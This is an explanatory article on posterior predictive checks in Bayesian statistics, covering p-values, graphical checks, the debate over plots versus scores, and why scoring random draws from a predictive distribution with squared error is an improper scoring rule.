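# Posterior Predictive Checks as a Way to Score Probabilistic Models

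## What is a posterior predictive check?

A posterior predictive check is a Bayesian method for judging whether a probabilistic model fits a set of data. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many data sets of the same form as the real one, and compares them with the real data. If the real data are unusual compared with the simulated data, the model fails to capture some feature of the real data. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, trace the idea to a 1967 paper by Guttman and its formal definition to a 1984 paper by Rubin.

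The check is useful because a Bayesian analysis computes probabilities for its model's unknown quantities on the assumption that the model is right. These probabilities can be precise but wrong. Blei (2011) points out in *Posterior Predictive Checks* that looking at them will not reveal that the model was an unlikely source of the data. To find that out, one has to look at the data the model would produce.

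### From prior to prediction

A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to possible data sets. These probabilities usually depend on one or more unknown numbers, called parameters. For a coin, the parameter might be the probability of heads. We write $\theta$ for the parameters and $y$ for the observed data.

The likelihood, $p(y \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the observed data for a given value of $\theta$. If a coin lands heads with probability $\theta$ on every flip, independently, then a particular sequence with two heads and eight tails has likelihood $\theta^2(1-\theta)^8$. The prior distribution, $p(\theta)$, holds the probabilities that the analyst gives to the parameter values before seeing the data. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 alike. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the parameter values after taking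 the data into account:

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

The denominator does not depend on $\theta$. It only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Now suppose that someone repeated the whole experiment tomorrow, with the same unknown $\theta$. The result would be a replicated data set, $y^{\text{rep}}$. Its distribution under the fitted model is the posterior predictive distribution:

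$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta$$

Each value of $\theta$ implies a distribution for new data, and the integral averages these distributions, weighted by the posterior. Using a single best estimate of $\theta$ would be simpler, but it would ignore the remaining uncertainty about $\theta$ and make the predictions too narrow.

### The check, step by step

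Analysts rarely solve the integral. They simulate from it:

1. Draw one value of $\theta$ from the posterior distribution.
2. With that value, simulate a complete data set of the same size as the observed one.
3. Compute a test statistic $T(y^{\text{rep}})$, a number that depends on the data alone, such as the largest value.
4. Repeat these steps many times. The collected values form the reference distribution.
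5. Compute the same statistic on the observed data and see where $T(y)$ falls in the reference distribution.

The second step is easy to get wrong. A single draw of $\theta$ must generate the whole replicated data set. The slides of *BDA lecture 8a*, from a course on Bayesian data analysis, use a normal distribution to model Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882. Each replicated data set has 66 values from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are drawn once for that data set. Drawing new parameters for each value would let the uncertainty about them average out within the data set, and the replications would be too similar to each other.

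The analyst also has to decide what a replication holds fixed. In a regression, where the model predicts an outcome from other variables, analysts usually keep those variables fixed and simulate only the outcomes. For example, when Gelman and colleagues reanalyse deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64, they keep the number insured at each age fixed and simulate only the number of deaths.

### Ten flips of a coin

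*Edward* (Tran, Kucukelbir and colleagues, 2017), which describes a software library for probabilistic modelling, gives a small example. A child flips a coin ten times and gets 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, where 1 stands for heads. She assumes that the flips are independent and that each has the same probability of heads. The paper does not check this model against the flips, but doing so takes only a little arithmetic.

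With a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, $\theta^2(1-\theta)^8$. This makes it a Beta(3, 9) distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean is 3/12, or 0.25, a little above the observed share of heads because the uniform prior pulls the estimate towards one half.

The test statistic here is the number of heads, and the child saw two. Replicated data sets have no heads with probability 0.12 and one head with probability 0.21, so they have two or more with probability about 0.67. Two heads is therefore an ordinary result under this model.

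Another statistic is the number of switches, the places where the sequence changes from heads to tails or back. The child's sequence has three. Replicated sequences average 3.1 switches and have three or fewer with probability about 0.55, so this statistic shows no misfit either.

The two results are not equally informative. The posterior depends on the flips only through the number of heads, so the model is already fitted to that number, and replicated data will tend to match it whatever it was. If all ten flips had come up heads, the posterior would have been Beta(11, 1), and replicated data would have had ten heads with probability 11/21, or about 0.52. With this prior, no outcome of ten flips can make the number of heads look unusual.

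The number of switches depends on the order of the flips, which has no effect on the posterior. It therefore tests the assumption that the flips are independent, which fitting the model could not correct if it were wrong. A coin that tended to repeat its last result would give too few switches, and one that tended to alternate would give too many.

Even so, the test is easy for the child's coin to pass, because she flipped it too few times. Two heads in ten flips can produce between one and four switches. Replicated data have at most one switch with probability 0.18 and at least four with probability 0.45, so no arrangement of her two heads would have looked strange.

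### The posterior predictive p-value

The probabilities in the coin example are tail areas of the reference distribution. The standard one is the posterior predictive p-value, the probability that replicated data give a test statistic at least as large as the observed data do:

$$p = \Pr\left[\,T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\,\right]$$

The estimated p-value is the share of simulated data sets that satisfy the inequality. It is 0.67 for the child's heads and 0.59 for her switches. The 0.59 and the earlier 0.55 add up to more than one because both tails include the chance of exactly three switches. A value near 0 or 1 means that the model seldom reproduces this feature of the data, but the p-value is not the probability that the model is correct.

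The independence test is more informative for longer sequences. In Predictive Science Lab's course notes, *Posterior Predictive Checking*, the instructor picks fifty flips by hand, trying to imitate a fair coin. The number of heads, 22, is consistent with a fair coin, since 45.8% of 1,000 replicated data sets have more. But the instructor alternated too often. The sequence switches between heads and tails 36 times, and none of the 1,000 replications has more switches. For fifty flips from a simulated fair coin, which had 26 switches, 21.6% of replications had more.

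Nalborczyk's blog post *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking* gives an example of the opposite failure. The data are 90 appointments for a psychology study, each marked as kept or missed, and the model again assumes independence. The data contain 28 switches between kept and missed, while the replications average about 42, and 9,929 of the 10,000 replications have more than 28. Kept and missed appointments each came in runs, which Nalborczyk attributes to the time of day. This suggests changing the model so that the probability of attendance varies with the hour.

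A model that describes the data badly can still pass a check on a statistic that its parameters were fitted to match. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a guide for users of the Bayesian modelling language Stan, fits a Poisson distribution to counts with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. A Poisson distribution has a single parameter that sets both its mean and its spread, so at a mean of 5 its standard deviation is only about 2.2. The p-value for the mean is 0.49, which indicates a good match. The p-value for the standard deviation is zero, because no simulated data set was as spread out as the real one. The guide recommends choosing statistics that test "something other than the fit of a parameter".

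Sometimes the natural measure of misfit involves the parameters as well as the data. Gelman and colleagues call such a quantity a discrepancy. A common one adds up the squared distances between the observations and their expected values, each divided by its variance:

$$D(y;\theta) = \sum_i \frac{\left(y_i - \mathrm{E}(y_i \mid \theta)\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y_i \mid \theta)}$$

Because $\theta$ is unknown, $D$ has no single observed value to compare with the reference distribution, so the algorithm computes $D$ twice for every draw of $\theta$, once on the real data and once on the replicated data. The p-value is the share of draws in which $D$ is at least as large for the replicated data as for the real data. In the mortality example, where the model required death rates to rise with age at an increasing pace, the p-value was 6.3%, which is low enough to raise doubts about the model but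 not to settle them.

### Losses and scoring rules

A different way to put a number on a model is to penalise its predictions. The simplest penalties apply to a single predicted value $\hat{y}$. A point loss compares that value with the outcome $y$, and the most familiar is squared error:

$$L(\hat{y}, y) = (\hat{y} - y)^2$$

Averaging the squared error over many cases gives the mean squared error, one of the summary measures that *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) examines. Squared error suits a forecaster who has to give a single number. The best number to give is the mean of the forecaster's distribution, and the penalty depends on nothing else about that distribution.

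A Bayesian model, however, predicts with a whole distribution. A scoring rule is a penalty $S(P, y)$ for a predictive distribution $P$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. The logarithmic score, for example, is large when the distribution gave the outcome a low probability (or, for continuous outcomes, a low probability density):

$$S(P, y) = -\log p(y)$$

The child's fitted model assigns a probability of 0.25 to heads on the next flip. Its logarithmic score is 0.29 if the coin lands tails and 1.39 if it lands heads.

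Some scoring rules would reward a forecaster for announcing a distribution other than the one they believe. A proper scoring rule rules this out. Let $S(P, Q)$ be the expected penalty for announcing $P$ when outcomes really follow $Q$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the rule proper if, for every $P$ and $Q$,

$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q)$$

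and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. The true distribution then has the lowest expected penalty. Some of the literature flips the sign: Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so that higher is better.

For example, the Brier score penalises a stated probability $p$ that the coin lands heads by $(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which simplifies to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The formula has the same form as squared error, but $p$ is a probability rather than a guessed outcome. Replacing $p$ with random guesses from the model is a different practice, and its use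 is disputed.

### Two questions

Blei's notes include two questions for the modeller, "Is my model good enough?" and "in what ways isn't it?" Much of the disagreement over posterior predictive checks comes from using them to answer both.

To find out where a model fails, the analyst chooses statistics for the features that matter and examines each one separately, often in plots. Each fault found this way may suggest a revision. In the Poisson example, the excess spread suggests a distribution with a second parameter. Blei distinguishes this process from model comparison because its aim is to decide whether and how to change one model, rather than to choose among several.

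Judging how good a model is requires a number that means the same thing for different models. Tran and colleagues write that the checks can measure the gap between simulated and real data numerically, and they list model comparison and selection among the possible applications, though they recommend running many checks to get an overall picture of the fit. But the coin's p-values of 0.67 for heads and 0.59 for switches can't be read as scores for the model, because the higher one comes from a statistic that could not have exposed a fault. Under a proper scoring rule, no other distribution scores better on average than the true one. The five steps of the check don't guarantee this, because the analyst can choose any statistic.

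## How do statisticians use the check, and why do many prefer plots to scores?

The statisticians who developed the check wanted analysts to choose which features of the data to check, because a model can match one feature and miss another, and which features matter depends on what the model is for. Gelman and colleagues also recommend looking at plots wherever possible, with p-values as a supplement.

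### How the check developed

Guttman's 1967 paper brought the idea of a future observation into the problem of testing a model's fit. In 1980 George Box gave model checking a place of its own in Bayesian analysis. Box's argument, as Blei presents it, starts from the joint probability of the data and the parameters, which splits into two factors:

$$p(y, \theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The first factor is the posterior distribution, which serves for estimating the parameters if one accepts the model. The second is the prior predictive distribution, the probabilities that the model gives to data sets before anyone has seen any data:

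$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

If the observed data are improbable under $p(y)$, the model is suspect. Box thus separated estimating a model's parameters from criticising the model.

Rubin's 1984 paper changed the reference distribution by simulating data with parameter values from the posterior, where Box had used values from the prior. Rubin chose the posterior because he was asking what we would expect to see if someone repeated the study that produced the data. If the model is suitable, the repetition should resemble the original in "relevant ways", which the test statistic defines.

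The two checks can disagree completely. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, the data are 100 values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. The values average 5.1, and the prior is vague, allowing any mean between −100,000 and 100,000. The test statistic is the greatest distance of any value from zero, which is 8.1. After the model is fitted, the mean must be close to 5.1, and the statistic exceeds 8.1 in 149 of 1,000 replicated data sets, which is unremarkable. Under the prior predictive distribution, however, the mean would typically lie tens of thousands away from zero, and a statistic as small as 8.1 would occur less than once in ten thousand data sets. Box's check therefore rejects the model because of a prior that has almost no effect on the fitted result.

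In an exchange that Gelman (2014) published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland argues that analysts should want to be warned of a severe conflict between prior and data, because it may be a sign of miscoded data or fraud, which the posterior check can miss. He suggests reporting a prior check or a recalibrated check alongside the posterior one. Gelman answers that the fitted model may still be fine for the predictions the analyst wants to make.

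Those predictions depend on what the analyst imagines repeating. Rubin's example was a study of several drugs, where researchers may care about these particular drugs rather than new ones of the same kind. Gelman (2024), in *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference*, pictures the model as a building whose rooms contain urns of data. In Rubin's study, a room would be a population of drugs and an urn would be one drug. Drawing again from the same urns gives new data on the same drugs. Choosing new urns in the same room gives data on new drugs, and choosing a new room as well gives Box's check. A model can predict well for drugs with plenty of data and badly for new ones, so Greenland's extra check is worth making when the prior is meant to be informative.

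The 1996 paper by Gelman and colleagues added discrepancies that depend on the parameters. It grew out of a problem in Gelman's doctoral work on brain scans. A scanner had recorded about six million gamma-ray counts in 22,464 bins, and the task was to reconstruct an image from them. The discrepancy was the same scaled sum of squares as in the mortality example. With the true image, this sum would be around 22,464 and almost never above 23,000. The first model's best fit gave 30,000, so something was clearly wrong.

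But suppose an improved model gave 22,000. Fitting the image to the counts lowers the discrepancy, so even 22,000 might be too high. In a simple linear model, analysts can correct for this by subtracting the number of fitted parameters. Here the image could not have negative values, and its effective number of parameters was unknown. Simulating from the posterior distribution gives a reference distribution without requiring this number. If the discrepancy is allowed to depend on the parameters, the analyst also doesn't have to refit the model to every replicated data set.

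### What the plots show

The most direct plot puts the observed data next to replicated data. For a single variable, analysts often overlay smooth distribution curves, one for the observed data and perhaps a hundred for the replications. If the observed curve has a peak or a tail that the others lack, the model does not reproduce that feature.

Another common plot is a histogram of a test statistic over the replications, with a line at the observed value. It contains all the information in the p-value and also shows how far the observed value lies from the replicated values, in the units of the data. The choice of statistic matters as much as it does for a p-value. For the normal model of Newcomb's measurements, *BDA lecture 8a* gives the minimum as an example of a good statistic and the variance, which the model is fitted to match, as an example of a bad one. The plotting package bayesplot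 uses the mean by default, which the slides call "usually bad".

A discrepancy has a different value for each draw of the parameters, so Gelman and colleagues use a scatter plot. Each point is one draw, with the discrepancy for the real data on the horizontal axis and for the replicated data on the vertical axis. The p-value is the share of points above the diagonal. Residual plots, which are useful for regressions, show the differences between observations and predictions, usually against one of the predictors. A trend in these differences suggests that the model is missing a pattern in the data.

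The study of insured people's deaths shows what a plot can add. The model requires the death rate to rise faster and faster with age, and its p-value of 6.3% was inconclusive. A version of the check that compares each data set with its own best fit gave 10%. Gelman and colleagues then plotted nine replicated series of death rates as dotted lines and the observed series as a solid line. At the later ages, most of the replicated rates were higher than the observed ones, because the model's rate must rise fastest there and the observed rate stopped climbing. The observed rate was 18.7 deaths per thousand at age 59, 12.7 at 60, 8.7 at 63 and 16.8 at 64.

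Gelman and colleagues suggest that the insurer had probably screened out older people at high risk, which could make death rates level off among the insured even if they keep accelerating in the general population. The two p-values did not show this because they summarise the misfit over all thirty ages.

### Which plots mislead?

A plot can also hide a fault. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) points out that many popular plots make assumptions about the data that are often false. The smooth curves in overlays are usually kernel density estimates, which place a small bump on each observation and add the bumps together. This works for smooth data, but it blurs sharp limits, sudden jumps and values that occur many times. In one of the paper's examples, a fifth of the values from a normal distribution have been replaced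 by exactly 1, and the curve shows only an extra hump at 1.

Their recommendations depend on the type of data:

| Data | Plots that can mislead | Recommended plot |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, smooth, no limits | Few problems | Density curves |
| Continuous, with limits, jumps or repeated values | Default density curves; histograms with badly placed bins | Quantile dot plot, in which each of 100 dots stands for 1% of the data |
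| Counts | Density curves, if there are few distinct counts or many zeros | Rootogram, which shows how often each count occurs on a square-root scale, so that rare counts stay visible |
| Yes or no | Bar charts and density curves | Calibration plot |
| Unordered categories | Bar charts | A calibration plot for each category against the rest |
| Ordered categories | Bar charts and density curves | Calibration plots for the probability of being at or below each level |

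Bar charts fail as a check for yes-or-no data because they show only the overall share of yes answers, which even the simplest model can match. The number of heads could not test the child's coin model for the same reason.

A calibration plot compares the predicted probabilities with what happened. Of the cases the model gave a probability of about 0.7, roughly 70% should turn out to be yes. Säilynoja and colleagues use data from an experiment on pest control in city apartments, where the outcome is whether the traps caught any cockroaches. One model gives every apartment the same probability, and another uses information about the apartments. The bar charts for both models look fine and don't show a difference between them. The calibration plots show that the first model doesn't distinguish between apartments, and that the second is not confident enough when it predicts no cockroaches. A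 third model, with an extra component for apartments without cockroaches, has neither problem.

The usual calibration plot groups cases by predicted probability, and different groupings can produce very different plots. Säilynoja and colleagues instead use an algorithm that finds the groups from the data, assuming only that the true frequency never falls as the predicted probability rises. They also apply it to residual plots, which show that the second model overestimates the chance of finding cockroaches in apartments that had very few at the start.

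### Why look for faults instead of scoring?

The preference for plots follows from the view that the purpose of checking is "to learn how, in particular, this model fails", so that the analyst can improve the model or avoid relying on it where it is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) take this view in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They start from the premise that all models in social science are false. With enough data, an analyst could reject any of them at any level of confidence, so the analyst learns little from a rejection beyond the size of the data set.

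Model checking differs from ordinary hypothesis testing. In the exchange with Greenland, Gelman observes that researchers usually test a hypothesis they hope to reject, such as that a treatment has no effect. They check a model because they want to use it. A fixed threshold for rejection makes little sense for this purpose. When Gelman and colleagues deliberately fitted an inadequate model to data on the temperament of 93 infants, two versions of the check gave p-values of 2.4% and 5.8%. A 5% threshold would reject the model under the first version and keep it under the second, though both results point to a poor fit.

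No single ranking of models suits every use. Gelman and colleagues give the example of estimating a population total from a random sample. Some reasonable-looking models fit the sample total badly and estimate the population total badly, but can estimate the population median very well. An overall score would combine these results. A check on the sample total shows the problem to an analyst who needs the population total, and an analyst who needs only the median can ignore it.

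Comparing the models' posterior probabilities does not solve this, because it covers only the models that someone has thought of. Gelman and Shalizi explain that when all of them are wrong, the posterior tends to concentrate on the ones closest to the truth as measured by likelihood. These may still be far off on the quantity of interest, and the posterior does not show whether they are.

Their own example comes from research on income and voting in the United States. The first model gave the probability that a person votes Republican as

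$$\Pr(y = 1) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(a_s + b\,x)$$

where $x$ is income in five categories from −2 to 2, $a_s$ measures how Republican the state $s$ is, and $\mathrm{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. The coefficient $b$, the effect of income, is the same in every state. Graphs of the survey averages against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so the researchers gave each state its own coefficient $b_s$. The new model revealed that the gap between rich and poor voters is much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

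After the 2008 election, the researchers wanted estimates for ethnic groups as well. The graphs again showed misfit, and the researchers expanded the model to allow curved relationships between income and voting. They never computed the probability that any of the models was true. The graphs used fitted curves rather than full replicated data sets, but the reasoning is the same as in a posterior predictive check. A better score for the second model would have shown that it was an improvement, but would not have suggested varying the effect of income.

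Passing a check is also evidence for a model if the check was demanding. Gelman and Shalizi borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that would probably have found an error if there had been one. The child's ten flips were too few for a severe test of independence, but the ninety appointments were enough to expose the runs.

### Should a check end in a new model?

In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, Kruschke (2013) agrees that analysts should look for faults, and that rejecting a model everyone knows to be false achieves nothing. But he argues that once analysts find a fault, whether by eye or by a number, they should go on to write down a larger model that includes the suspected pattern and estimate it.

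Kruschke supports this with a simulated data set of fifty points. A straight line with normally distributed noise fits them poorly, and a plot shows that the points curve upwards. To measure the curvature, he orders the points from left to right, adds the residuals of the two end points and subtracts those of the two middle points:

$$T = (y_1 - \hat{y}_1) + (y_{50} - \hat{y}_{50}) - (y_{25} - \hat{y}_{25}) - (y_{26} - \hat{y}_{26})$$

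Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction for point $i$. The p-value is 0.116, which would not normally count against the straight line. Kruschke then fits a model with a squared term and a noise distribution that allows for outliers. The squared term's coefficient is about 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which is strong evidence that the trend is curved.

In the second example, Kruschke searches for anything odd in the improved model, which has the same form as the one that generated the data. The outliers seem slightly twisted around the middle of the plot. A statistic invented to capture this twist gives a p-value of 0.032, small enough to reject a correct model by the usual standard. Analysts can keep trying statistics until they get the p-value they want, whether small to reject the model or large to keep it. Expanding the model is harder to abuse, because an arbitrary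 extra parameter makes the estimates less certain and a sceptical prior can hold that parameter near zero.

Both examples are stronger evidence against p-values than against plots. The curvature statistic failed partly because it used only four of the fifty points, and Kruschke had already seen the curve in the plot. The voting researchers also followed his advice, building a larger model each time they found a fault.

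The disagreement is about faults that nobody knows how to fix yet. Gelman and Shalizi hold that finding such a fault is still worthwhile, citing Newtonian physics around 1900, whose problems were visible before relativity or quantum mechanics could replace it. Blei also credits Rubin with the practical point that fitting ever larger models just to find out where to stop is too much work. A test statistic can show that something is missing without a model of what it is. Kruschke's advice is sound when the analyst can describe the missing pattern, as with a curve. But the larger model then needs its own check, and at some point the analyst has to stop after a check without building another model.

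### The limits of judging by eye

Kruschke notes that what people want to find can affect which patterns they see. Plots of replicated data offer some protection by showing how much the pattern varies by chance, but analysts still have to decide how large a difference matters. Säilynoja and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in overlaid curves and recommend adding a graphical test. For each observation, the analyst computes the predicted probability of a value at least as low. If the predictions are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test plots their cumulative distribution with a band that should contain the whole curve 95% of the time. Because the test is a plot, the shape of the curve suggests what is wrong, and the band gives different analysts the same standard.

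An analyst who revises a model after each plot also risks fitting the peculiarities of one data set. Gabry, Simpson and colleagues recognise this danger of using the data twice in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017). They recommend looking for single measurements that strongly influence the result, and adding only modest extensions that stay centred on the previous model. Gelman wrote in 2024, judging from experience, that any correction for this would be minor in his own applied work. He was replying to a question from Richard Artner, who had found no research measuring how much repeated checking and revision harms predictions on new data.

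Plots also take time to read. An analyst can easily look at one calibration plot for each of three categories, but this becomes impractical with several hundred. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest computing a number for the miscalibration of each category and using it to decide which ones to plot, so that a person still inspects the faults. Someone who wants software to choose among several hundred models can't inspect them all and has to rely on the number alone.

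## What goes wrong when random draws from a model are scored with an ordinary loss?

Software can score almost any probabilistic model by the average error of its simulated values. It draws many values from the predictive distribution, compares each with the observed outcome using a point loss such as squared error, and averages the losses. The model with the lowest average is judged best. Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, call this strategy "logically broken", because a modeller can always score at least as well by replacing the distribution with its mean.

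For a predictive distribution $p$ and an outcome $y$, the score is the expected loss of draws:

$$L(p, y) = \mathrm{E}\left[(Z - y)^2\right], \qquad Z \sim p$$

Here $Z$ is the random draw, and $y$ is fixed. The formula is appealing because it turns any loss for single values into a score for whole distributions. Gressmann and colleagues write that Bayesians "occasionally" use it under the name of posterior predictive checks. In a footnote, they describe it more strongly as common usage in Bayesian machine learning, citing the paper on the Edward library, though whether Edward works this way is a separate question. They exempt statisticians, who use the name for "a series of semi-graphical sanity checks". Their criticism is therefore of the score, not the plots. Gneiting and Raftery had already noted in 2005 that this score is not proper.

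### Where the extra penalty comes from

The argument for squared error takes a few lines of algebra. Write $m$ for the mean of the predictive distribution, $\mathrm{E}[Z]$. The error of a draw has two parts, the distance from the draw to the mean and the distance from the mean to the outcome:

$$Z - y = (Z - m) + (m - y)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(Z - y)^2 = (Z - m)^2 + 2(Z - m)(m - y) + (m - y)^2$$

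Now average over the draws. The first term becomes the variance of $Z$. The middle term vanishes, because $m - y$ is a constant and draws lie above and below their own mean by amounts that cancel. The last term does not involve $Z$ at all. What remains is

$$L(p, y) = \mathrm{Var}(Z) + (y - \mathrm{E}[Z])^2$$

The second term is the squared error of predicting the mean. The first is an extra penalty for spread that does not depend on $y$, so a wide distribution gets the same penalty whether the outcomes vary a lot or hardly at all. This holds for every outcome, whatever the true distribution is.

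The critics credit *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) with a closely related result. If outcomes follow the predictive distribution, the expected squared error of its mean equals the distribution's variance. In the decomposition, predicting with a random draw adds the variance a second time, so a draw from a perfectly accurate distribution has exactly twice the expected squared error of the mean.

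Other losses behave similarly if they are convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Squared error has this property, and so does absolute error, $|\hat{y} - y|$. For any convex function $\phi$, Jensen's inequality states that

$$\phi(\mathrm{E}[Z]) \le \mathrm{E}[\phi(Z)]$$

For a fixed outcome, let $\phi(z)$ be the loss of predicting $z$. The left side of the inequality is then the loss of the mean, and the right side is the expected loss of a random draw, which can equal the loss of the mean but never be lower. Suppose that a model gives the values 0 and 2 equal probability. If the outcome is 1, every draw misses by 1, while the mean is exactly right. If the outcome is 0, the mean and the draws both have an average absolute error of 1, but the average squared error is 1 for the mean and 2 for the draws.

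The best point to choose depends on the loss. In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) work out what a forecaster should announce under several improper scores. Under the squared loss of draws, the best announcement is a single value at the true mean. Under the absolute loss of draws, it is a single value at the median, the point with half the probability on either side.

Even when the loss is not convex, some single value has an expected loss at least as low as that of a random draw. The model draws without knowing the outcome, so the expected loss of drawing is a weighted average of the expected losses of the values it might draw, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term.

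### The true distribution can lose to a bad guess

Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0, 1)$. A prediction with mean $m$ and variance $v$ has an expected loss of $v + m^2 + 1$, where the final 1 is the variance of the outcomes.

| Prediction | Penalty for spread | Expected squared error of the mean | Expected loss of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 4)$, too wide | 4 | 1 | 5 |
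| $N(0, 1)$, the true distribution | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $N(0, 0.25)$, too narrow | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0.9 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

The score correctly ranks the true distribution above the one that is too wide. But it ranks the narrow one higher still, and it ranks a model that always predicts 0, with no uncertainty, highest of all. The last row shows a worse failure, where a model that always predicts 0.9 gets the centre of the distribution wrong as well as its spread, yet still scores better than the true distribution. So does any other fixed value less than 1 away from zero.

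A model can improve its score without collapsing to a single point. Draws from $N(0.9, 0.01)$ have an expected loss of 1.82, which is better than the true distribution's. Yet this model places nearly all its probability between 0.6 and 1.2, where only about 16% of the outcomes fall, so anyone who relied on its uncertainty would be wrong most of the time.

The score does rank models correctly when the uncertainty in each model's predictions is accurate. Each model's expected loss is then twice the variance it leaves unexplained, so the model that explains the most variance has the lowest loss. Suppose that a known variable $x$ accounts for 40% of the variance in the outcomes above, and the rest is unpredictable normal noise. A model that uses $x$ and has the correct remaining variance of 0.6 has an expected loss of 1.2, while a model that ignores $x$ and predicts $N(0, 1)$ has an expected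 loss of 2.

The ranking can fail when one of the models is overconfident. Always predicting 0 has an expected loss of 1, lower than the 1.2 of the model that uses $x$, so a user who trusted the score would discard a useful predictor in favour of a constant. The ranking is reliable only if someone has already checked that every candidate's uncertainty is accurate, which is a large part of what a score for probabilistic models is supposed to test.

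### The same problem with yes-or-no outcomes

For labels such as yes and no, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Suppose the true probability of yes is 0.7, and a model that assigns yes this probability draws its answers at random, answering yes 70% of the time. The probability that it draws yes and the outcome is no is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The probability that it draws no and the outcome is yes is also 0.21, so its error rate is 42%. A model that always answers yes is wrong only 30% of the time.

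If the model states a probability $p$ for yes, the error rate of its draws is

$$0.7(1 - p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$$

This error rate falls steadily as $p$ rises. Moving from the correct 0.7 to 0.9 lowers it from 42% to 34%, and claiming certainty lowers it to 30%. Brehmer and Gneiting give the general rule that the best response is always to put all the probability on the more likely label. They also point out that machine learning already has names for this score, such as the mean probability rate. For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals the mean absolute error of the stated probability, $|p - y|$.

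The Brier score is strictly proper and so avoids the problem, as a worked example with the same probability in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also shows. The two scores are closely related. With labels coded as 0 and 1, a draw from the model has variance $p(1-p)$, so the decomposition becomes

$$\text{error rate of draws} = \text{expected Brier score} + p(1 - p)$$

At $p = 0.7$ both terms are 0.21. The Brier score alone is lowest there, but as $p$ rises toward 1, the added term shrinks faster than the Brier score grows.

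### What follows from the argument?

Gressmann and colleagues conclude that if the mean always matches or beats the full distribution, modelling the distribution brings no advantage, and "one could have restricted oneself to point predictions in the first place". They regard this as a reason to reject the score. They report that some people in machine learning instead argue that only point predictions matter, because they win these comparisons. That argument is circular because it assumes that the score is a fair test of probabilistic predictions.

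Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general way to make an improper score proper: work out the forecaster's best response to the score, then score that response instead of the original forecast. For squared error, this gives the squared error of the mean. For yes-or-no outcomes, it gives the share of cases in which the more likely label is wrong. Neither score improves when the forecaster gets the rest of the distribution right. Under the second, a stated probability of 0.51 gets the same score as 0.99. The change removes the incentive to understate uncertainty, but the result is an ordinary score for point predictions.

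Gressmann and colleagues also consider comparing further summaries of the draws, such as their variance and skewness. They object that no finite list of such summaries can distinguish the true distribution from every other one. A complete list would in effect describe the whole distribution, and scoring the distribution directly would be simpler.

The argument does not apply to the posterior predictive checks that compare observed and replicated data sets. In the normal example, a replicated data set from the model that always predicts 0 would consist entirely of zeros. The observed data would have a standard deviation of about 1, so a plot or a p-value for the standard deviation would reveal the fault. The model with the lowest loss in the table is therefore the easiest one for such a check to reject. The two methods disagree because the check compares the variation in the replications with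 the variation in the data, whereas the loss penalises each draw for missing one particular outcome.

Gressmann and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to support averaging over a posterior distribution. Some scoring rules, including the logarithmic score, are convex, which here means that a mixture of several distributions never scores worse than the distributions score on average. A Bayesian should therefore average the predictions over the parameter values instead of sampling one value and predicting with that.

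In the example of the child's ten coin flips, announcing her posterior mean of 0.25 for the next flip gave a logarithmic score of 1.39 for heads and 0.29 for tails. If she instead announces a probability drawn from the posterior, her score averages 1.52 for heads and 0.30 for tails. The posterior mean scores better in both cases, though only slightly for tails. Vehtari and Ojanen add a more basic objection to judging a model by the average score of its sampled parameter values. This average can rank models, but it doesn't specify what to predict with the best one.

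### Judging predictors as black boxes

The objection to scoring draws is a short note in a much longer paper by Gressmann and colleagues, which seeks a fair way to compare predictors of any kind. They illustrate the comparison with two cats in closed boxes, one Bayesian and the other frequentist, meaning that it uses no prior distribution. Both cats receive the same training data and produce predictive distributions for the same test cases, and an evaluator compares these predictions with the outcomes. The evaluator does not need to look inside the boxes, because how a cat arrived at its predictions has no bearing on whether they are accurate. Even a prior counts only as a setting of the box, like any other choice its builder makes without using the data.

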